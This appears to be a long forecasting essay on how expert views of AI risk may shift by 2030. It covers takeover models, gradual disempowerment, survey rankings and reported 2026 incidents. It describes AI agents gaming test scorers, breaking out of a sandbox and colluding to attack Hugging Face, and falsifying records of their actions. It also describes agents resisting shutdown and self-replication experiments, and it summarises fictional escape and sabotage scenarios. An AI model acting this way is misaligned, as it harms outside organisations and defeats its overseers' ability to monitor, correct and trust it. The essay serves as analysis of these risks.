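The first admission weakens their original argument the most. In 2025 they held that risks come mainly from deploying AI, so the speed of progress in the laboratory wasn't directly relevant. But slow adoption doesn't protect against a system that escapes while its developer is testing it. The second admission weakens their claim that commercial pressure would keep AI under control. They now say that control is an unsolved problem and that companies will keep up with more capable agents only if they invest enough in it.

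Narayanan and Kapoor kept their main conclusion. They think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour will become obvious while AI systems are still far from able to do serious harm. The agents covered their tracks badly, and the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. Many AI safety researchers draw the opposite lesson because they expect agents to learn to reason covertly, in which case later systems would give less warning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody yet knows whether companies will change their behaviour, and they call this a test of how useful their framework is.

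If this view is right, experts in 2030 will treat rogue agents as one cause of particular harms, such as cyberattacks, and will rely more on control and better defences than on alignment. An expert who becomes convinced that progress will be slow could also lower her overall estimate of the risk without changing her view of how dangerous faster progress would be.

Support for the view may also depend on the news. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it disappointing. Writing in AI as Normal Technology that September, Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge strange. They suggested that people won over by the release might not understand the thesis, which doesn't depend on how good any one model is. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, want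 it to be true.

### Common ground with AI 2027

The best-known opposing account is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as the Knight essay. It argues that AI systems may soon automate AI research and then improve extremely quickly. In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

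The statement relies on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do almost everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Both thought AI might outscore the best experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that tests often miss misaligned behaviour, and that current AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own. They would also require companies to be open about their safety measures, and they think rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

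They still disagree about what happens later:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 among three authors | Not soon, because it requires long feedback from the real world |
| What do high test scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to being automated | Little about whether AI can replace people at a job |
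| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Outside obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, hold it back |
| Can control work without alignment? | Only for weaker systems | It will help to manage the effects of AI, and alignment is useful but not the only defence |

This makes it hard to predict that either side will win by 2030. If both sides expect similar things until strong AGI arrives, and it arrives after 2030, both can say that events went as they expected. The agreement may already need revising. It described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, but eight months later hundreds of agents were working together to attack Hugging Face.

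Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their view. According to Asterisk, they think that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly without people. In August 2026 they published two case studies, which they list in *The newsletter at a glance* as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan had earlier said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. This test would be hard to judge, because people can disagree about how general the assistant must be and how often it may fail.

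### The case that AI's aims are easier to shape

Older arguments about AI takeover were often based on a system that follows a written objective literally and ignores what its makers meant. Modern language models, by contrast, first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which teaches them a great deal about what people mean by their requests and what people consider cruel or dishonest. Developers then reward the models for good answers. On this view, developers are steering a system that already has a detailed idea of human values, so they don't have to define those values from scratch.

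One objection is that a system can understand a value without holding it, as a con man understands honesty. Optimists answer that training changes the system itself, so if developers reward honesty across millions of varied tasks, it may become one of the system's aims. They also reject the argument that misalignment is likely because many different sets of aims could produce the same good scores, since training doesn't select among those sets at random. For example, countless possible programs would label their training photographs correctly and fail on every new one, yet image-recognition systems usually cope with new photographs. This is a fair criticism of simply counting the possibilities, but it doesn't show which aims training tends to produce. If the people giving the rewards make predictable mistakes, a system could learn to please them instead of doing what they want.

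The economics blogger Nicholas Decker gives a more practical version of the argument, which Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. Decker was objecting to *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of ability and use it to study alignment before going further. He compares alignment to aviation safety, where engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They find a fault, such as metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next, and they test for many faults before anyone dies. Decker concludes that "we should expect alignment to happen by default".

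Alexander replies with a story about Decker, who falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons make him do their clerical work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon learns to avoid both. The demons then decide to create millions of human slaves, until people outnumber demons by a thousand to one, and to give the slaves great strength and access to the source of the demons' own power. Decker's good behaviour so far is very weak evidence of what he would do then.

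The story is a good warning against trusting behaviour observed only under supervision. But it assumes part of what the two sides disagree about, because Decker arrives in Hell already wanting to be free, whereas the optimists claim that a model's aims come from its training. Alexander also wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, so these responses are less independent than they look.

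If the optimists are right, experts will become less worried even if AI progress is fast. In Carlsmith's original estimate, cutting the chance that alignment is hard from 40% to 10% would reduce the total risk from 5% to about 1.25%. The median expert in LEAP's surveys gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress, and that figure should fall. Slow adoption alone would give experts no reason to lower it, so repeating LEAP's question could help show whether the optimists' arguments or slow adoption was making experts less worried.

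If Decker's comparison with aviation holds, repairs should last and tests should predict how a system behaves in use. His method would be failing if developers kept fixing one kind of deception only to find it again in a new form, or if systems behaved well only when they recognised a test. Many safety researchers see the incidents of 2026 as a crisis for alignment. People who share Decker's view can still treat them as early faults for engineers to repair, so they are unlikely to change their minds unless the same faults return after the repairs.

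## The view that the main danger will be something else

People who expect fear of an AI takeover to grow and people who expect it to fade could both be focused on the wrong danger. *Is the nature of AI risk completely misunderstood today*, a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, covers this possibility. It lists dangers that people were debating when it opened, apparently in 2023, including existential risk from misalignment, unemployment, unfairness, and a lack of security in critical applications. Traders bet on whether something "completely different and very important" will generally be considered the main risk of AI in 2030. The market's creator will settle the question on 31 December 2030, based on the consensus of researchers. In September 2025 the price implied a 30% chance of yes, and apparently only 25 people had traded.

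One reader asked whether an idea would count as completely different if three posts about it had appeared by 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The creator answered that it is easy, in hindsight, to find an obscure precedent for almost any idea, and set a rule. A topic counts as new if, when the market opened, it had fewer than half as many preprints (papers posted online before peer review) as the least popular danger on the list.

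The rule defines how obscure a forerunner can be, but not how broad a topic can be. When another reader asked about people using AI to create deadly viruses, the creator classified this as a lack of security in critical applications. If categories are that broad, few dangers would be completely different from all of them.

The market resolves to yes only if researchers agree on one main danger and that danger is new. If they agree in 2030 that bioterrorism is the biggest threat, takeover will have lost first place but the market will still resolve to no, so the 30% is not the chance that experts will stop seeing takeover as the main danger. If there is, for example, a 40% chance that researchers agree, and a 20% chance that the danger is new if they do, the chance of a yes is only 8%. The market price looks too high, though it is weak evidence anyway because it comes from 25 people betting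 play money.

The creator may also struggle to identify a consensus. In a related Manifold market, *If AGI turns out to be a disaster*, traders predict the main cause of such a disaster. Someone settled the market before any disaster had happened, and Manifold reopened it because authoritative sources had not reached a consensus.

A more modest version of the view is that experts in 2030 will rank first a known danger that few of them rank first today. People who hold it care more about how a danger would arise than how likely it is, because a remedy for one danger can make another worse. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a July essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, gives an example. Restricting the best AI models to governments and trusted companies would make it harder for terrorists to misuse them, but easier for those governments and companies to dominate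 everyone else.

### How the takeover model has already changed

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made famous a picture of the danger in which a single system pursues a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, and becomes so capable that nobody can stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) still lists the book among the conventional accounts, in which AI systems seize control rapidly.

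Language models, which learn from human text, fit this picture badly. Alex Turner, one of the AI safety experts McLean interviewed, said AI had not turned out to be a "literal genie" that always misreads a request. If it had, someone who wanted a small program to print a cute message whenever she logged in would have had to specify her operating system, the program's length and how much memory it could use. Instead, a few words were enough. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a person ordered it.

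Experts have also changed their minds about what the first generally intelligent system will look like. Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected it to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, because AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough of the time. He suspected people were repeating the mistake with language models. If he is right, today's risk models may describe the wrong kind of system.

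The takeover model survived this change. Seven of the 17 experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 accepted the takeover story to some degree, and most of the others may not have discussed it. Later versions have new details. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a system called Sable manipulates its own training, escapes, and releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. In *AI 2027*, each model helps build the next, until a badly misaligned one deliberately makes its successor worse. The July 2026 essay describes *AI 2027* as much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden leap in ability.

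That writer thinks a takeover has become less likely, since current models usually fail in ways related to the task they were given and don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. In the LessWrong discussion of *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a reader objected that this is not very reassuring, because a system told to maximise profits could take power from its makers in order to do what they asked.

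Over about a decade, many experts changed their view of what the dangerous system would be and how it would go wrong, but still expected the same outcome. This history is good evidence that risk models change in their details, but weaker evidence that experts will consider a completely different danger the main one by 2030.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the fact that economies and governments depend on human work. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century. The argument then runs as follows:

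1. Companies replace workers with AI, which they can copy cheaply and run without breaks. A company that refuses loses business to one that doesn't.
2. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers come to depend on AI even more.
3. Households earn less, so the economy responds less to what they want. Strikes and boycotts lose their force.
4. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens, whose work no longer pays for the state.
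5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which removes obstacles to replacing more people.

People might be richer than today but have almost no say in what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live. Past dictatorships needed workers and soldiers, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think that limit could disappear. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the pressure comes from competition between companies and between states.

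Voters could interrupt this process. The July 2026 essay argues that a permanent underclass is untenable while democracy lasts, because American voters in both parties dislike AI and governments would have to respond to widespread hardship. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether voters would act before companies had enough influence to stop them. *Why do we need social singularity?* identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while people still did most of the work, governments and companies would continue to need them.

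Labour's share of output would be one indicator of this kind of disempowerment. If it is still near 60% in 2030, the process will have barely started in the American economy, and experts who fear it will be relying mostly on theory. Some people already take the theory seriously. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes a Manifold market on how AI would kill everyone, in which the leading answer at the time was a "slow squeeze" on resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic.

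### Seizure of power by a few people

A would-be dictator has always needed thousands of soldiers, police officers and tax inspectors, and some of them resign, refuse orders or talk to journalists. AI systems doing the same jobs might not. The July 2026 essay describes a hypothetical government that orders AI tax agents to go after its political opponents. Existing laws weren't written for surveillance and official decisions on the scale AI could allow, and American courts and legislators may be unable to restrain the executive because they have been slower to adapt to AI.

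Success at alignment could make this danger worse, since a system that reliably obeys its user is useful to someone planning a coup. One answer is to train AI to refuse to help. Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models include a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. The essay's writer supports the aim but expects refusal to fail as the main defence, because a system on a classified network has no access to news or outside contacts and may not be able to tell that its work is part of a power grab, and because armed forces will demand systems that follow predictable rules. The writer would rather give courts, legislators and the press powerful AI of their own to monitor the government.

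Some experts already considered concentrated power the larger danger when McLean interviewed them. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance that AI would cause extreme and lasting inequality at about 5%. She favoured publishing AI models for anyone to use. Another interviewee considered this an existential threat because people could misuse the models.

### Many agents, and many causes at once

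AI systems that seem safe individually can be dangerous together. They might collude, compete for resources, or pass errors to one another. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour while automated trading programs reacted to one another. Testing each program alone would not have revealed the problem. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has made this risk easier to take seriously.

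Researchers had already begun to treat risks from multiple agents as a separate danger. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks, in 2024 and later added a category for them, as the law firm Burges Salmon reports in *MIT living AI Risk Repository*. Lawmakers have paid these risks less attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the catalogue, used a language model to check which risks a large collection of AI governance documents covers. Multi-agent risks and the concentration of power were among the least covered.

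There may also be no single main danger. The July 2026 essay suggests that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of several problems. It compares this to 1914, when no country intended a four-year world war. In one of its scenarios, job losses turn the public against AI, and terrorists then use it in an attack. A frightened American government restricts new models to its own agencies and the companies that build them. China begins a secret programme in response, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first. *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) similarly warns against treating the dangers as competing scenarios, because many could happen at once.

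This version is hard to forecast because a survey could miss it even if it became popular. An expert who believes in the hot mess might choose unemployment, terrorism or war if she had to name one danger. Four of McLean's interviewees leaned strongly towards this kind of uncertainty and expected a chain of events too complicated for a simple story.

### What 272 experts ranked highest

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of these dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered the 24 categories in MIT's catalogue. For most questions, experts rated only the categories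 they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies took no new measures against them:

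| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

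The scores are so close that another group of experts could easily have ranked them differently. The probabilities are high partly because the threshold is low. LEAP's median of 1% by 2030 under rapid progress was for a catastrophe about 800 times as deadly. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried, especially about their own specialities.

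The ranking doesn't show whether concern about takeover has declined relative to other dangers. "Dangerous capabilities" includes abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned systems or malfunctions. AI that pursues its own goals was a separate category, with about a 17% chance of catastrophe, or 9% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. With the same precautions, the chance fell to 7% for competition but only to 11% for concentration of power. One expert explained that the companies building AI are often best placed to profit from it, which technical fixes can't easily change.

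Every expert could also choose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8%, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left them out of their top three. Next were concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and surveillance (22.1%), and loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If opinion is this divided in 2030, no danger will be "generally considered" the main one.

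The study probably undercounts slow dangers. Saeri and colleagues note that people may find it easier to picture a million deaths from a weapon than from gradual social change, and five years is a short time for gradual disempowerment to become catastrophic. The experts also answered before the attack on Hugging Face, so their answers don't show whether it changed their view of multi-agent risks.

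### A test for 2030

A fair test needs a list of known dangers that nobody can edit later. The December 2025 version of MIT's catalogue would work well. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), it contains more than 1,700 entries. The test could go like this:

1. Someone saves a copy of that version now.
2. In late 2030, an organiser recruits a panel in the same way as the Delphi study and asks each expert to describe the main danger in her own words. The 2025 experts chose from a list, so they had no way to vote for a danger that was missing from it.
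3. Judges who don't know what anyone predicted look for an entry that matches the most common answer. It must have the same cause and lead to the same harm by roughly the same steps.
4. If they find one, they check whether its category was among the five top concerns in 2025.

The judges have to compare individual entries, because the 24 categories are too broad. If experts in 2030 named failures among interacting agents, a judge who checked only the categories in a saved copy of the original 2024 catalogue would think the danger was new, because MIT hadn't yet created a category for it. A judge who read the entries might find an earlier description. The catalogue can also have gaps. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the catalogue's makers warned it might miss emerging risks and that their own biases might have affected it.

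A critic could reply that the view can never fail. Almost everything has a forerunner, but whatever danger experts name in 2030, supporters of the view can point to some detail that nobody had described before. Opponents can just as easily find an old paper that mentions something similar. This is a strong objection to the claim that experts have completely misunderstood AI risk. With more than 1,700 entries to search, the judges will probably find a match, and anyone who makes that claim should accept in advance that a match means they were wrong.

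The claim that a different known danger will rank first can be shown wrong more clearly. For the broad panel, it is wrong if the most common answer in 2030 is one of the top five concerns of 2025. Using all five is fairer than using only the first, because just five percentage points separated them. Weapons and concentrated power are both among the five, so neither would count as a surprise.

Takeover needs its own test, because AI pursuing its own goals wasn't among the Delphi panel's top five concerns even in 2025. Those who put takeover first were mostly AI safety specialists, like the ones McLean interviewed. An organiser could ask a similar group in 2030 how AI would be most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If the most common answer is still takeover by a misaligned system, the prediction that these specialists would come to fear something else more will have been wrong.

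## Whether AI systems act dangerously outside tests

In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether METR or a project with similar aims would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Of all the questions due by 2030, this one was the most likely to bring the two groups' estimates of the risk closer together.

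In 2023, METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the abilities an AI agent would need to manage its own resources, evade shutdown and cope with new problems (METR, 2024). An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. By the end of 2026, evaluators had good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves in a laboratory, mixed evidence that they can get the resources to keep running, and little evidence that they can survive a determined attempt to switch them off.

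### Copying

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. To replicate, a model has to get the file onto another computer, install the software and start the copy. In May 2026 Palisade Research published an experiment in which models broke into vulnerable servers and set up working copies of themselves, which could then do the same to another target. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Alibaba's Qwen completed the cycle unaided. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* points out that the experiment is not evidence of AI systems spreading uncontrolled on the internet.

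In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) then tested models on cheap household electronics to see whether a replicating model would need a data centre. Their team ran one model, slowly, across 15 Android TV boxes. A small model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps of replication separately but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the entire process in a simplified test. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would catch up by the end of 2026.

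In the Engadget feature *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Computer worms, programs that spread between machines without human help, have existed for decades. A worm built around an AI model would differ mainly because it could work out how to use a device its makers had never seen. It would also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days, which would give defenders some time.

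### Resources

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether models can obtain computing resources, copy a model's weights, install them elsewhere and keep the copy running. In the first evaluation, models could start up cloud servers but struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks, and their copies tended not to last. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about whether the latest ones would fail at the same points.

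Someone also has to pay for the servers. A person could give an agent a budget and an account, or the agent could use machines that belong to someone else. Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be most likely inside an AI company, where powerful servers and the software for running models are already in place. An agent there wouldn't have to pay for servers. But the company could search its own machines much more easily than anyone could search the whole internet, so copies there may also be easier to remove.

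### Avoiding shutdown

The best evidence on shutdown comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored them. METR assessed whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

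The companies took part voluntarily, and each could have withdrawn without METR telling anyone. METR admits that its need to stay on good terms with them affected some decisions, such as how hard it pushed back on their redactions. Even so, it had much better access than earlier outside evaluators.

Other experiments measure whether agents will resist a shutdown, not whether they would succeed. According to the Bulgarian news report *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, researchers from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told AI agents to shut down another AI system. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, and did so more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked permanent. Results like this probably won't change many minds. In 2023 participants considered the similar question of whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI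 models pursuing intermediate goals the takeover model predicts, such as self-preservation. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 21% either way, and the median sceptic would move only from 0.10% to 0.15%. One participant said such demonstrations were not very difficult to produce.

Human oversight may matter as much as the agents' abilities, because an agent can avoid shutdown for a while simply by going unnoticed. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he described companies relying on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

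### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. It meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the outside world. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

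At OpenAI's invitation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there analysing more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could get passing scores on impossible tasks, and less to steal the answers. They could already produce answers the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained them.

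The scale of the agents' cooperation is more troubling than their motive. One agent acted as coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway, though at least one refused. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

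IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* summarises OpenAI's account of the damage. The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and exposed a limited amount of private data. OpenAI said the attack didn't affect customer data or interrupt any services. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never released.

METR's investigators had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the records, and OpenAI could remove private information from the published report. They did not examine a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which was outside their remit. In an article reproduced by Common Dreams, two experts objected that everyone known to have examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent, and that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate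 it. These limits make the exact totals less certain. The central finding is that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had ordered, and it seems secure because OpenAI had little reason to invent it.

### Other incidents in 2026

ČT24's *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government website that holds health insurance statistics.

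In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control. In one, a Claude agent manipulated people during security tests that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

In November 2026, after problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the American homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. Investigators traced the problems to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Public fear of rogue agents makes such mistakes more likely, so a forecaster should wait for an investigation before treating an outage as evidence of dangerous AI behavior.

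### Predicted behaviour or faulty engineering?

People who take the takeover model seriously can point out that it predicted much of this. Nobody asked the agents to attack an outside company or falsify records. They did both because it seemed useful for getting a good score, as instrumental convergence would predict. The incidents also occurred at three competing companies, so it is hard to blame one careless team.

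The opposing reading is that engineers made ordinary mistakes. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, told them to hack, and ran them in a sandbox with a security hole. The agents were pursuing a test score, and METR's account of their main goal doesn't include survival or lasting power. They did little damage for such a large group. Engineers can repair tests and fix security holes, and they have so far stopped every such incident by switching the models off.

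Activity in the July attack fell mainly because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't detect unusual activity until 19 July. These facts weaken the claim that developers found and contained the attack. If the agents had been trying to make lasting copies of themselves, they would have had a week to do so before OpenAI noticed.

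Finding the cause could help decide between the two readings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to check whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The engineering explanation will be much more plausible if a few faulty training tasks caused the behaviour and removing them ends it, but hard to defend if the behaviour returns under different training.

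### Has anyone settled the question?

Nothing published so far settles the 2023 question. No evaluator has concluded that the most advanced models have all three abilities, and METR reported in the spring that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment highly robust. The July attack doesn't settle it either, because the agents weren't trying to replicate and most of them stopped when their runs ended.

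The wording could still cause an argument later. The first part requires only that models can "devise effective strategies" for replication, and the laboratory results may already satisfy it. The last part is much harder to judge. Under the question's fuller criteria, a system must be able to resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. One judge might accept a system that rents servers from several companies and replaces any copy that disappears, while another might require it to hide in well-guarded data centres from people looking for it. A copy that survives for a month on a forgotten television box has not shown that it can resist removal, because nobody has tried to remove it.

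The choice of evaluator matters too. The UK AI Security Institute would surely count as a project with similar objectives, but it is less clear that a research team inside Anthropic would. A sceptic could reasonably object to a company judging how dangerous its own model is.

### Should a sceptic be more worried?

A sceptic doesn't have to wait until 2030 to respond. In 2023 the median sceptic said she would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. Suppose that, after the experiments and incidents of 2026, she now gives a yes a 20% chance instead of 1%. Her estimate should become:

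0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.10% = 0.28%

This is more than twice what the same figures implied in 2023, though still tiny compared with the concerned group's 20%. She could keep her old estimate only if she still thought a yes very unlikely, or had decided it would mean less than she once thought. One sceptic gave reasons in advance for discounting a yes: the systems might have the abilities only in a weak form, might never use them in the real world or harm anyone, and might be unable to improve themselves, and a yes would probably make people strengthen their defences.

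These are fair objections to treating replication as proof of a coming catastrophe, but the July attack weakens one of them, because the agents used dangerous abilities against a real company. A sceptic who asked for demonstrations instead of theory has now seen AI systems cooperate to break rules, and should raise her estimate somewhat. She has no reason to adopt the concerned group's figure, though, because she hasn't seen AI systems try to gain lasting control.

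None of the 11 sceptics from 2023 seems to have said publicly how the incidents affected their estimate, and LEAP last asked its superforecasters about catastrophe shortly before the attack. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting the abilities of current AI, is openly alarmed. In October, he drew attention in *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) to reports of AI agents gaining unauthorised access to American bank accounts and to an attack on French supermarket refrigerators that agents may have assisted. But his concern includes criminals who use agents, and a person can fear attacks on infrastructure without expecting human extinction.

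Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and says it might be the last one. Her surprise is informative because she has studied this danger for years and still hadn't expected what she found. But she was already worried, so her reaction isn't evidence that sceptics are changing their minds.

### What would count before 2031

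METR's next assessment could provide the clearest evidence for the concerned side if it found that a rogue deployment could survive a competent security team's attempts to remove it. A higher success rate at copying in a laboratory would add much less, because Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeds most of the time.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a prediction that can be checked sooner. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was describing a capability, so the absence of an attack by September 2027 wouldn't by itself prove him wrong. But if evaluators find then that the best models still can't keep control of hijacked computers, his warning was premature.

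Sceptics said they would respond most strongly to deaths. If AI systems killed large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1.3%, but gave these events only about a 0.2% chance of happening. In a less extreme scenario, a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own systems, costing at least $10 million, after it sought power. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes close, but shelving a product is different from destroying it. Even if the scenario clearly occurred, the median sceptic would put the risk at only 0.20%.

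Years without a finding would favour the sceptics, but perhaps only slightly. If no evaluator had reached this conclusion by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would lower her estimate from 25% to about 23%. But when the same group spent ten minutes on a nearly identical question instead of about an hour, the corresponding median was 12%, so it is unclear how reassured they would be. Some of them also said that they would be slightly less worried if an evaluator did reach this conclusion, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

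A finding that no AI system has kept copies of itself running outside tests would be more informative now than in 2023, when models may simply not have been capable enough to copy themselves. If models can easily copy themselves in laboratories but still can't keep running when people try to remove them, sceptics will have good evidence that ordinary defences work. That holds only if evaluators keep getting access to the best models and publish what they find. Otherwise, there might be no reported cases because nobody was allowed to look.

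## Whether alignment is proving easier or harder

The July attack showed what some agents do when a task gives them a reason to break rules. It doesn't show whether developers can train later systems to behave better, which mattered a great deal to the concerned group in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed should work. The median concerned participant would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 2% if such a solution existed by 2030, and at about 24% if it didn't. No other development they asked about would reassure the group as much. The median sceptic would stay at 0.10% either way.

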